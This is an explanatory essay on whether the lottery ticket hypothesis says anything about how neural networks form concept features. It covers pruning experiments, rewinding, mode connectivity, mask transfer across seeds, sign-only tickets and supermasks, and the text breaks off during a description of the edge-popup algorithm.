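# Whether the lottery ticket hypothesis says anything about how networks form concept features

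## What the hypothesis says and what a concept feature is

The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large neural network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could match the accuracy of the whole if trained alone from those same starting weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They wanted to explain why engineers can remove most of the weights from a trained network with little loss of accuracy, even though the small networks that remain were considered hard to train from scratch.

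Some writers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, later read the hypothesis as a different claim from the one Frankle and Carbin made. On this reading, the random weights already contain detectors for concepts such as dogs or the past tense, and training selects those detectors.

### Weights, training and masks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel. Each neuron in its first layer computes a weighted sum of those values and then applies a simple rule to the result, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of a layer's neurons are called its activations. They are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. In symbols, the network is f(x; θ),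 where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights.

Before training, the weights are random. A seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes these starting weights, θ₀, along with the order in which the training examples arrive. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. At each step the training program measures the loss, a number for how wrong the network's answers are, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower it. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

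θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the size of the step. In practice the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The rule updates all the weights together and has no step that searches for subnetworks or concepts.

Pruning removes weights from the full, or dense, network. A mask m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. Multiplying it entry by entry with the weights θ (written m ⊙ θ) sets the pruned weights to zero and keeps the rest. A toy network with 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, about 10³⁰. Each mask defines a subnetwork, most of these subnetworks overlap, and a single random initialization gives them all their starting values. In the lottery analogy, the initialization is the draw and each subnetwork is a ticket, so a larger network has more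 tickets.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The version of the paper that Frankle and Carbin published in 2019 states the hypothesis precisely. Train the dense network from θ₀ with SGD, and suppose that it reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at step j, with test accuracy a. Now choose a mask m and train the masked network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) on the same data, holding the mask fixed. Suppose that this one reaches its lowest held-out loss at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is some mask for which

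a′ ≥ a,  j′ ≤ j  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ counts the weights that the mask keeps and |θ| counts the weights in the dense network. The small network is at least as accurate, takes no more steps, and has far fewer weights.

A subnetwork that meets these conditions is a winning ticket. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the ticket as the pair (θ₀, m), where θ₀ is the initial weights and m is the mask that selects which connections to keep. The same connections with newly drawn weights are a different ticket, which may not be a winning one. Liu and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from the stronger claim that some subnetworks of a random network perform well without any training.

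The formal statement is that a mask exists, and it includes no method for finding one. Frankle and Carbin give a separate procedure: train the dense network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, and train the resulting network. Because this procedure needs a finished training run, the mask it produces carries information from the training data. Frankle and Carbin suspect that a winning ticket's pattern of connections encodes a bias suited to the task. The ticket's weights were all present at the start, but the procedure uses the results of training on the data to select them from a huge number of possible subsets.

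The same paper also offers an "untested conjecture" that "SGD seeks out and trains a well-initialized subnetwork" when it trains the whole dense network in the ordinary way. This goes well beyond the hypothesis, which concerns what would happen if somebody trained the subnetwork alone. Since SGD moves every weight at every step, "seeks out" has to be shorthand, presumably for the idea that the changes that make the dense network accurate fall mostly within one subnetwork that had good initial weights. If so, this would help explain why large networks train more easily than small ones, because they have more candidate subnetworks.

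In the first version of the paper, from 2018, Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a large network trains successfully because one of its subnetworks drew a lucky initialization. By 2019 they had moved this explanation out of the hypothesis and into a separate conjecture. Someone who read the first version could reasonably conclude that the hypothesis describes how training works.

Neither version of the hypothesis is about features. The formal statement compares accuracy, training time and the number of weights. Accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks could be equally accurate while their neurons respond to quite different things. Frankle and Carbin wonder in their discussion whether large networks "might explicitly contain simpler representations", and an appendix remarks that some features may be more useful to a network than others, but the hypothesis doesn't depend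 on either remark.

### What it takes to have a concept

A concept feature is a neuron or direction in a network's activations that tracks a property people can name, such as "dog" or "past tense". If a layer has d neurons, its activations on an input x form a list of d numbers, h(x), which is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction φ in that space is also a list of d numbers, and the weighted sum φ·h(x) gives the strength of the feature on that input. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a one in that neuron's position and zeros everywhere else.

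Researchers have not agreed on what "feature" means on its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons and the nodes of small causal subnetworks among the things the term can refer to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, partly because a network might detect something nobody has named yet, such as a chemical structure. That is a good reason not to make a general definition depend on human vocabulary. But the claim about lottery tickets concerns concepts such as dogs and verb tenses, so the narrower notion of a concept feature fits here.

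People use quite different findings to say that a network "has" even a simple concept like "dog". One is selective response, where a neuron fires strongly on pictures of dogs and weakly on everything else. Researchers check for this by showing the network many pictures and recording the neuron's activation. Selectivity comes in degrees, and a neuron that seems to respond to dogs may turn out to respond to fur.

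A concept can also be decodable from a layer's activations. To test this, a researcher trains a second, usually small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether the picture shows a dog. If the probe succeeds, the information is recoverable from that layer, even if no single neuron there is selective for dogs. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

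A concept is easy to decode when the probe is powerful. The pixels of a photograph contain the information about whether it shows a dog, so a sufficiently elaborate decoder can recover "dog" from any layer that preserves most of the pixel information, even in an untrained network. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise researchers to prefer simple probes and to compare them with probes trained on random representations.

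The most demanding of the three is use: the network's output depends on the feature. Observation cannot establish this, so the researcher has to intervene. One method takes the direction w that a linear probe found and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h̃. If the network gets worse at recognizing dogs, that is evidence that it was using the information. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may also hold the same information somewhere else.

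Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to show that information can be present without being used. The map carries information about the city's streets and about which inks the printing works had in stock. A visitor who walks across town by the map uses only the information about the streets, although a printing expert could read the ink information off the paper. Yetman's conditions for representing something therefore include both carrying the information and playing a role in the mechanism behind behaviour. Freiesleben's definition, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduces, similarly requires that part of the model activates when the concept is present and that manipulating that part affects the prediction.

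By these standards, decodability alone is not enough. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this point in its title, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) adds that part of a network can influence the answer even where a probe can decode little from it.

Superposition makes all of this harder to measure. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues rely on this fact to explain how superposition is possible. If five features in a two-neuron layer are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, then activating one at strength 1 produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, for each of its two neighbours, though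 neither is present. A network can tolerate such false readings if features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can filter some of them out.

If a network stores concepts this way, a neuron that responds to dogs may also respond to something unrelated, such as car bonnets, and deleting one weight may slightly disturb several features. So a mask that keeps 5 percent of the weights won't necessarily keep 5 percent of the features. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

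### Four claims

With these distinctions in hand, the idea that lottery tickets explain concepts separates into four claims.

- The trainability claim: a sparse subnetwork exists that trains well alone. This is the lottery ticket hypothesis itself.
- The selection claim: ordinary training of the dense network works by finding and training such a subnetwork. This is Frankle and Carbin's conjecture.
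- The pre-existence claim: the network already computes its later concept features at initialization, before any training.
- The precursor claim: small differences in the starting weights bias which features form, or which neurons carry them.

None of these claims implies the next, as an imagined case shows. Suppose that after training, neuron 317 in a late layer of an image classifier fires on dogs and almost nothing else, and that the classifier no longer recognizes dogs when that neuron is silenced.

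Suppose a mask that keeps one weight in twenty yields a winning ticket, so the trainability claim is true of this network. Suppose also that neuron 317 in the dense network gets most of its input through weights that the mask would delete. Then the selection claim is false, because the dense network learned about dogs mainly through weights outside the ticket, even though the ticket could have learned about them alone.

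Suppose the selection claim is true, so that the important part of dense training happens inside the ticket, and suppose neuron 317 belongs to the ticket. Before training, the neuron may still respond about equally to dogs, lorries and blank walls. Its starting weights could have been lucky for a reason unrelated to dogs. For instance, its activations might have had a strong effect on the output, which let gradient descent shape it quickly. Such a neuron is well placed to learn but is not yet a dog detector, so the pre-existence claim is false in this case.

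Pre-existence could be true and the precursor claim false only in a more contrived network. Its wiring would have to make neuron 317 fire on dogs regardless of the random seed. The feature would then exist before training, and changing the starting weights would not affect whether or where it formed.

The reverse combination is far more natural, and it is easy to mistake for pre-existence. Suppose that at step zero neuron 317 responds to dogs slightly more than its neighbours do, too little for anyone to notice. Gradient descent enlarges the difference over thousands of steps. Under another seed, neuron 52 has the slight advantage and becomes the dog neuron. The initial difference determines which neuron will carry the feature, but training on pictures of dogs builds the detector. A researcher who worked backwards from the trained network would find a trace of the dog neuron in the random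 weights, and might wrongly report that the detector had been there all along. None of this requires the network to contain a winning ticket.

The pre-existence claim also depends on what "having" a concept means. If it means that a powerful enough probe can decode "dog" from the untrained network, the claim is nearly trivial, since the pixels contain the answer. If it means that some untrained neuron responds selectively to dogs, researchers can test the claim by measuring how neurons respond. If it means that the network uses a feature to judge whether an image shows a dog, an untrained dense network doesn't yet have the concept, because the weights leading to its "dog" output are random and it makes no such judgement.

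## Finding winning tickets, and why larger networks need rewinding

Frankle and Carbin mostly worked in repeated rounds of training the network, deleting some weights and resetting the rest, a method called iterative magnitude pruning. Most of what researchers know about tickets comes from networks that this method produced.

### Pruning in rounds

The loop starts with a dense network that has random weights θ₀ and a mask m made entirely of ones.

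1. Train the masked network m ⊙ θ₀ to the end.
2. Rank the surviving weights by size, ignoring their signs, and put a zero in the mask for the smallest 20 percent.
3. Reset every remaining weight to its value in θ₀.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new mask.

Each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of the original weights. Three rounds leave 51 percent, seven leave 21 percent, and fifteen leave about 3.5 percent. Finding a ticket with 21 percent of the weights therefore takes seven complete training runs before anyone can train the ticket itself, and the first of those is the ordinary training of the dense network. Deleting all the unwanted weights after a single run takes less computation and also yields tickets, but Frankle and Carbin found smaller ones when they pruned in rounds.

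Step 2 ranks the weights by their size after training. Suppose one weight starts at 0.02 and training raises it to 0.45, while another starts at 0.30 and shrinks to 0.01. The loop deletes the second weight and resets the first to 0.02. Someone who saw only θ₀ would have had no reason to prefer the first.

Frankle and Carbin first ran the loop on Lenet, a small network with about 266,000 weights, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured learning speed by the step at which the loss on held-out examples was lowest, which is where an engineer would stop training early. The ticket with 21 percent of the weights reached that step 38 percent sooner than the dense network. Accuracy also rose by just over 0.3 percentage points at most, and fell back to the dense network's level only when 3.6 percent of the weights remained. The gains were larger for small image networks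 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

### The same mask with fresh weights

A ticket could owe its success to its pattern of connections or to its starting weights. To separate the two, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask and drew new random weights three times. With 21 percent of the weights remaining, the original Lenet ticket reached its lowest held-out loss 2.51 times faster than these reinitialized networks and was half a percentage point more accurate. The reinitialized networks took about one and a half times as long as the dense network to reach their lowest loss. Their accuracy fell below the dense network's when 21 percent of the weights remained, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not do so until 2.9 percent remained.

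So the starting weights matter on this task, not just the connections. The connections also seem to contribute, since on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, moderately pruned masks with fresh weights kept their accuracy or improved on the dense network.

The control doesn't explain *why* the original weights help. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in a ticket move further during training than the other weights do. This is evidence against the simplest version of the pre-existence claim, in which the original weights help because they are already close to their final values and training barely has to change them. It doesn't settle the matter, because the distance weights move is a poor guide to what a neuron detects. If training doubles all the weights going into a ReLU neuron, including its constant offset, the weights have moved a long way but the neuron still responds to exactly the same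 images.

The control also can't distinguish a lucky start from a tailored mask. The loop produced the mask by training from θ₀, so the mask fits those initial weights, and new weights break the fit. Performance would drop whether the kept weights were unusually good for learning digits or were ordinary and the mask suited the particular solution that training reaches from θ₀.

In some networks the control lowers accuracy much less. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the control on Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight, and adds a harsher version that keeps only the number of weights in each layer and redraws their positions at random. In two standard image networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, both versions were about as accurate as the winning ticket. Much of the ticket's advantage in those networks must come from how pruning divides the weights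 among layers, and a count of weights per layer can't encode a feature detector. The gap between the ticket and its randomized versions was largest for ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, so the finding doesn't extend to every architecture.

### Failures on larger networks

In their original paper, Frankle and Carbin had trouble finding winning tickets in deeper networks. On VGG-19, with its 20 million weights, the loop found none at the usual learning rate (the step size η in gradient descent) of 0.1. The pruned networks did no better with their original weights than with fresh ones. At a rate of 0.01, the subnetworks came within a percentage point of the dense network's accuracy but didn't match it. When the learning rate rose gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps, a technique called warmup, the loop found tickets in VGG-19 with as little as 1.5 percent of the weights. For a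 20-layer residual network, a type in which some connections skip over layers, they found no settings that produced tickets at the usual rate, even with warmup.

In 2019, Zhuang Liu and others, and separately Gale and others, reported that they could not find winning tickets in large vision models such as ResNet-50. Zhuang Liu's group also found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80 percent of its weights, restart training from new random values and still match the original accuracy, which suggested that the starting weights didn't matter.

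Frankle and Carbin reproduced the VGG-19 result and replied that such a large network has more weights than it needs. They argued that almost any initialization works up to some level of pruning, and that the original weights matter only beyond it. They reported VGG-19 tickets at up to 98.5 percent pruning, where reinitialized networks were much less accurate. Their reply explains the experiments on newly initialized weights, but not why tickets appear at one learning rate and not another, or why ResNet-50 yielded none.

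### Two copies and a straight line

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) traced these failures to the randomness of training. Even with fixed starting weights, two runs differ because the program shuffles the examples and often crops or flips the images at random. To measure how much this matters, they trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different shuffles. They call this instability analysis.

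Call the two final sets of weights θ¹ and θ². Mixing them in different proportions gives a series of networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθ¹ + (1 − α)θ²,  0 ≤ α ≤ 1

If E is the error rate, the height of the barrier between the two copies is

max over α of E(θ(α)) − ½[E(θ¹) + E(θ²)]

Suppose each copy gets 8 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong. The barrier is one percentage point if the worst mixture gets 9 percent wrong, and 82 points if it gets 90 percent wrong, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable at step k if the barrier was below 2 points. The two copies are then linearly mode connected, meaning a straight path of low error joins them.

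Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. A neuron might respond to wheels in one copy and to fur in the other, and the neuron with averaged weights may respond to neither. A low barrier therefore suggests that the two copies reached much the same solution, with the same neurons in the same roles.

When the researchers copied the dense networks at step 0, only LeNet on MNIST was stable, with a barrier of less than one point. For every other network, the error midway between the copies rose to the level of guessing. These networks all became stable later in training, and their pruned subnetworks generally did so before the dense networks. The table gives the accuracy of subnetworks that start from their step-0 weights and shows when each network becomes stable. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and an epoch is one pass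 through the training data.

| Network and data | Weights kept | Dense accuracy | Pruned, original step-0 weights | Same mask, fresh weights | Pruned network stable from | Dense network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | step 0 | step 0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | step 500 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
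| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 30% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

In the four larger networks, the original weights gave almost no advantage over fresh ones. The subnetworks that failed were also the unstable ones. The same pattern held when the training recipe changed. With a lower learning rate, the ResNet-20 subnetwork was stable at step 0 and reached 89.0 percent accuracy, slightly above its dense network's 88.8. But the lower rate also reduced the dense network's accuracy, which was 91.7 percent with the standard recipe.

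The same group had already proposed a remedy, rewinding, in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). It changes only step 3 of the loop, which now resets the surviving weights to their values θₖ at an early step k of the dense network's training. With this change, Frankle and colleagues found subnetworks of all four larger networks that matched the dense networks' accuracy. These subnetworks became accurate at about the same rewinding step as they became stable. For ResNet-20, the two steps coincided at sizes from about 51 percent of the weights down to 13 percent.

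Part of this pattern could have been an artefact, because copies made later in training have less time to drift apart. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the dense ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving every pair of copies a full-length training run whatever the value of k, and found that the barriers hardly changed.

With rewinding, the hypothesis is no longer about subnetworks at initialization. Five epochs of ResNet-50 training amount to more than 6,000 gradient steps and 6.4 million image presentations. For ResNet-20, 500 steps of 128 images each make 64,000 presentations. Those are small fractions of a full run, but the weights are no longer random. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets", since they had not won any lottery at initialization, and called them "matching" instead, though many later papers still call them tickets.

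A rewound ticket is poor evidence about what random weights contain. Suppose a researcher found a working dog detector in a ResNet-50 subnetwork at epoch 5. The first five epochs of training on photographs, including many of dogs, could have built it. To support the pre-existence claim, the researcher would have to find the detector at step 0, where these experiments produced no accurate subnetwork.

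### Steadier training instead of a later start

Larger networks may still have winning tickets at initialization, because the hypothesis is only that a ticket exists, and the loop is just one way of looking for it. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, argued that the loop fails because training is too noisy, and that a steadier method would allow the weights to be rewound all the way to θ₀.

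They mainly changed the batch size, the number of examples averaged to estimate each gradient. Larger batches give less noisy estimates. They pruned ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, resetting the weights to θ₀ each time. With the usual batch of 128, the pruned networks did no better than reinitialized ones. Around 512 the results were mixed, and with larger batches of up to 2,048 the original weights had a clear advantage. The barriers between copies disappeared as the winning tickets appeared, which fits the earlier finding about stability. Maene and colleagues reported similar results for ResNet-50.

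The claim that winning tickets are trainable from initialization therefore holds for some larger networks, given the right training method. But the same random weights yield a winning ticket with one batch size and none with another, so whether a ticket wins can't depend on the random weights alone.

### Tickets that relearn an old solution

Pruning a trained network produces a sparse solution in which the surviving weights keep their trained values. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that a ticket wins because it relearns this solution, not because of luck.

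They first asked whether tickets are simply easier to train than other sparse networks. They measured gradient flow, the sum of the gradient's squared entries, which estimates how much the next step will lower the loss. The tickets had poor gradient flow, much like sparse networks with random weights. Even so, a ResNet-50 ticket with 20 percent of the weights, rewound to step 5,000, reached 75.75 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The dense network reached 76.75 percent, and sparse networks that started from fresh weights reached at most about 70.7 percent. The method again failed on one large network, VGG-16, whose ticket scored 0.10 percent, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes.

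Evci and colleagues then compared the ResNet-50 and MNIST tickets with the pruned solutions they came from. Each ticket started in the same basin of attraction as its pruned solution, the region from which gradient descent leads to the same minimum. After training, the ticket computed nearly the same function as that solution.

This fits how the loop works. Step 2 deletes the weights that ended up near zero, so the trained solution survives almost intact. Step 3 resets the remaining weights to their initial values, and the next run carries them towards the same solution. If the training noise is strong enough to push the second run to a different solution, the mask no longer fits and the ticket fails. A network with fresh weights starts in the wrong place for the mask, so the reinitialization control would come out as it did on MNIST even if θ₀ had been an ordinary draw.

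Similar solutions don't prove that the similarity causes the success. Steady training might produce both. Maene and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the current weights pointed in the same direction as a solution from an earlier round:

penalty = (λ / number of earlier solutions) × Σ cos²(angle between current and earlier weights)

The sum runs over all earlier solutions and compares only the weights still in the network. With λ = 2, the penalty was just strong enough to force a new solution in each round. The pruned networks then did about as well as reinitialized ones, so they were no longer winning tickets. The penalty didn't noticeably affect the reinitialized networks, so it hadn't simply made training harder.

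A negative λ rewards the network for returning to earlier solutions. This allowed small-batch training to produce tickets where it had previously failed, although they weren't as good as rewound ones. In another variant, the penalty applied only to the most recent solution, and the network returned to the one before it. Maene and colleagues concluded that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network.

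That conclusion covers only the tickets this loop finds, and a different search might find other kinds. The penalty's effect is also hard to interpret, because if the starting weights were well suited to one particular solution, forbidding that solution would hurt the ticket too. The experiment shows that a ticket has to return to the earlier region, but not why gradient descent originally found that region.

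The mask seems to guide the network back. According to *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025), the main finding of *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is that the mask from each round steers the next run to a solution linearly connected to the previous one, with no barrier between the two. On this view, the mask encodes the location of a solution that earlier training found.

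Researchers disagree about which solutions in the pruning sequence are connected. In their ResNet-20 experiments, Maene and colleagues found low barriers between successive rounds at medium levels of pruning, but not when the network had lost very few weights or very many. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared the dense solution directly with the final sparse one and found them connected, contrary to Paul and colleagues. They attribute the difference to variance collapse, in which averaging two networks' weights produces a network whose activations vary too little across inputs. This can create a barrier between otherwise close solutions. When they rescaled the activations to correct for it, the barrier stayed low.

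The selection claim is the conjecture that the dense network trains well *because* it contains a winning ticket. In the relearning account, the ticket trains well because the dense network was trained first. The conjecture could still be true, but a ticket that relearns an old solution would succeed either way, so its success is not evidence for the conjecture.

### Moving a mask to another seed

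If the mask marks the location of one solution, it should be of little use to a network with a different seed, and that is usually what happens. But the two networks may have found equivalent solutions with their neurons in a different order. Exchanging two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. A mask, however, identifies weights by position, so if neuron 3 in one network plays the same role as neuron 7 in another, copying the mask directly from the first to the second will remove the wrong weights.

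Adnan and colleagues corrected for this by reordering the mask. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different seeds, and pruned A to obtain a mask. They then paired each neuron in A with a neuron in B, layer by layer, so that the two networks' activations correlated as strongly as possible. They rearranged A's mask to match these pairs and used it to train a sparse version of B from an early step in B's training.

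The reordered mask usually worked better than the unaltered one, as three of their comparisons show. "Wide" here means a ResNet-20 with sixteen times the usual number of channels per layer.

| Network and data | Weights kept | Rewound to | Original ticket (A) | New seed (B), reordered mask | New seed (B), unaltered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | epoch 25 | 70.74% | 66.37% | 64.77% |
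| Wide ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | epoch 100 | 96.17% | 95.88% | 94.35% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | epoch 0 | 89.45% | 88.59% | 88.47% |

Reordering closed most of the gap between the new seed and the original ticket in the wide network, but only about a quarter of it on ImageNet. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet pairing was inaccurate, since their algorithm finds only an approximate match and they ran it on a small part of the data. Wider networks are easier to match and benefited more from reordering.

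The result gives some support to the part of the precursor claim about which neurons carry a feature. If a mask from one seed helps a network from another seed once the neurons are reordered, then the two networks probably share some of their organization, with the seed partly determining where each piece ends up. This support is indirect, because the experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether the paired neurons respond to the same concepts.

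The experiment also doesn't show that the shared organization was present at the start. The researchers had to train both dense networks to find the pairs, and in the main experiments they trained them to the end. When they trained B from its random weights at epoch 0, as in the last row, reordering the mask added only about a tenth of a percentage point. The reordered mask became much more useful once B had trained for a while.

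Adnan and colleagues also measured how much repeated runs differ by training a single ResNet-20 ticket five times on CIFAR-10 with different data orders and comparing the networks' predictions. Their disagreement score was 0.035, compared with 0.107 for five networks that used reordered masks with different seeds. Combining the predictions from the ticket's five runs raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points, from 91.15 to 91.43 percent, because the runs made mostly the same mistakes. Combining the predictions of the networks with reordered masks raised accuracy by more than two points, from 89.38 to 91.75 percent. The relearning account predicts this difference, since all five runs of one ticket should return to the same solution.

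### How much of the start a ticket needs

The relearning account leaves open how much of θ₀ the ticket needs in order to relearn. One proposal is that it needs only the signs. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), which also introduced supermasks, claimed that a ticket with new random weights trains well as long as each weight keeps its original sign. When a weight's input rises, a positive weight makes the next neuron more active and a negative weight makes it less active, so the signs fix the direction of each influence but not its strength.

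Later results were mixed. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos reported in 2020 that transferring only the weights' signs worked less well than transferring both their signs and sizes. Oh and colleagues traced the problem to the normalization layers, which adjust activations to a standard spread and then apply a learned scale and shift. The scale starts at one and nearly always stays positive, so its sign carries no information. The shift starts at zero, so applying a sign to it changes nothing.

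Their own experiments use the signs that the weights have *after* training. They pruned a network iteratively without resetting the weights between rounds, then recorded which weights remained and whether each was positive or negative. They then took a new random network, removed the same weights, gave the remaining ones the recorded signs but kept their random sizes, and trained it. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this succeeded if the normalization layers kept their trained values and failed if those layers were reset to their starting values.

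Oh and colleagues changed the pruning runs to remove the need for the trained normalization values. Each pass through the network used a random mixture of the current normalization values and their starting values, so that the final solution would tolerate resetting them. The mask and signs from these runs then worked with any random draw. With 27 percent of its weights, a ResNet-50 reached 74.65 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.20 using signs from the unmodified procedure and 75.26 for the dense network. With 14 percent of the weights, the modified procedure gave 73.65 and the unmodified one 71.94.

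The exact sizes of the starting weights, then, need not be special. But the result isn't a winning ticket in the original sense, where the mask may only delete weights from a random network. A random weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so imposing a given pattern of signs flips about half of the remaining weights. Earlier training on the images had determined which neurons were connected and whether each connection was positive or negative, so only the sizes of the weights were random in the network that Oh and colleagues trained.

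## Supermasks and what it means to find a network in random weights

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues reported masks that make a network accurate while all its weights are still random, and called them supermasks. Unlike a winning ticket, which still has to be trained, a network with a supermask can be used as it is. Supermasks are the strongest apparent support for the pre-existence claim, because if deleting weights from a random network leaves a working classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier and its digit detectors seem to have been there all along.

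But every method that finds a good mask uses labelled training data to choose it. This raises the question of how much of the classifier comes from the random weights and how much from the choice of mask.

### Masks that do part of training's work

Zhou and colleagues came to supermasks by studying how the values given to pruned weights affect a network. Iterative magnitude pruning holds these weights at zero. When they instead froze them at their random initial values, the networks usually did worse, except at high levels of pruning. They argued that training had been moving most of the pruned weights towards zero, so setting them to zero completed a change that training had almost made. To test this, they froze a pruned weight at zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise at its initial value. These networks matched the original procedure at low levels of pruning and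 beat it at high ones.

If masking achieves part of what training does, a mask should improve a network whose remaining weights are still random. An untrained network gets about 10 percent of MNIST digits right, which is chance, and a random mask doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues trained a network, reset its weights to their initial random values, and deleted those that hadn't ended up large in training. Accuracy rose to nearly 40 percent. It reached about 80 percent when they kept only weights that had ended up large and with the same sign they started with. A weight that went from −0.1 to 0.5 is deleted under this rule, because resetting it to −0.1 would push the next neuron in the wrong direction.

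Applying such a mask to random weights gives a rough copy of a trained network. Weights that are small in the trained network are zero in the copy, and most of the others are random numbers with the same sign as their trained values.

The researchers then trained masks directly. They froze every weight at its initial value and gave each one an adjustable number s, which set the probability of keeping that weight at 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For each batch of images, they drew a mask from these probabilities and used gradient descent to adjust the values of s. In another variant, they also scaled up the kept weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The three CIFAR-10 networks have two, four and six convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

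| Network and data | Random weights, mask from a trained network | Random weights, learned mask | Random weights, learned mask with scaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Zhou and colleagues thought the results for learned masks suggested that a network at initialization "already contains powerful subnetworks that work well without training".

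One of their variants makes it harder to believe that the random weights hold anything elaborate. They gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude and kept only its random sign. Masks from trained networks then worked better, with accuracy rising from 79.3 to 86.3 percent on MNIST and from 24.0 to 41.0 percent for Conv6. Learned masks did at least as well as before. So random signs are enough for a supermask, and the weights within a layer don't need to differ in magnitude.

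### Edge-popup

Drawing a new mask for every batch makes learning noisy, because a large network almost never gets the same mask twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues removed this source of noise with an algorithm called edge-popup (*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, 2019). An edge is a connection between two neurons, and each edge has one weight.

1. Freeze the random weights and give each one a score.
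2. In each layer, keep the k percent of weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
3. Run a batch of labelled images through this subnetwork and compute the loss.
4. Update the scores of all the weights, including those that are currently off.
5. Return to step 2 with the next batch.

Step 4 needs a trick. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient of the loss with respect to the score is zero. Edge-popup computes the gradient as if the score multiplied the weight directly. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

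s ← s − α · (∂L/∂Iᵥ) · w · Zᵤ

where Zᵤ is the output of neuron u, Iᵥ is the total input to neuron v, and α is the step size.

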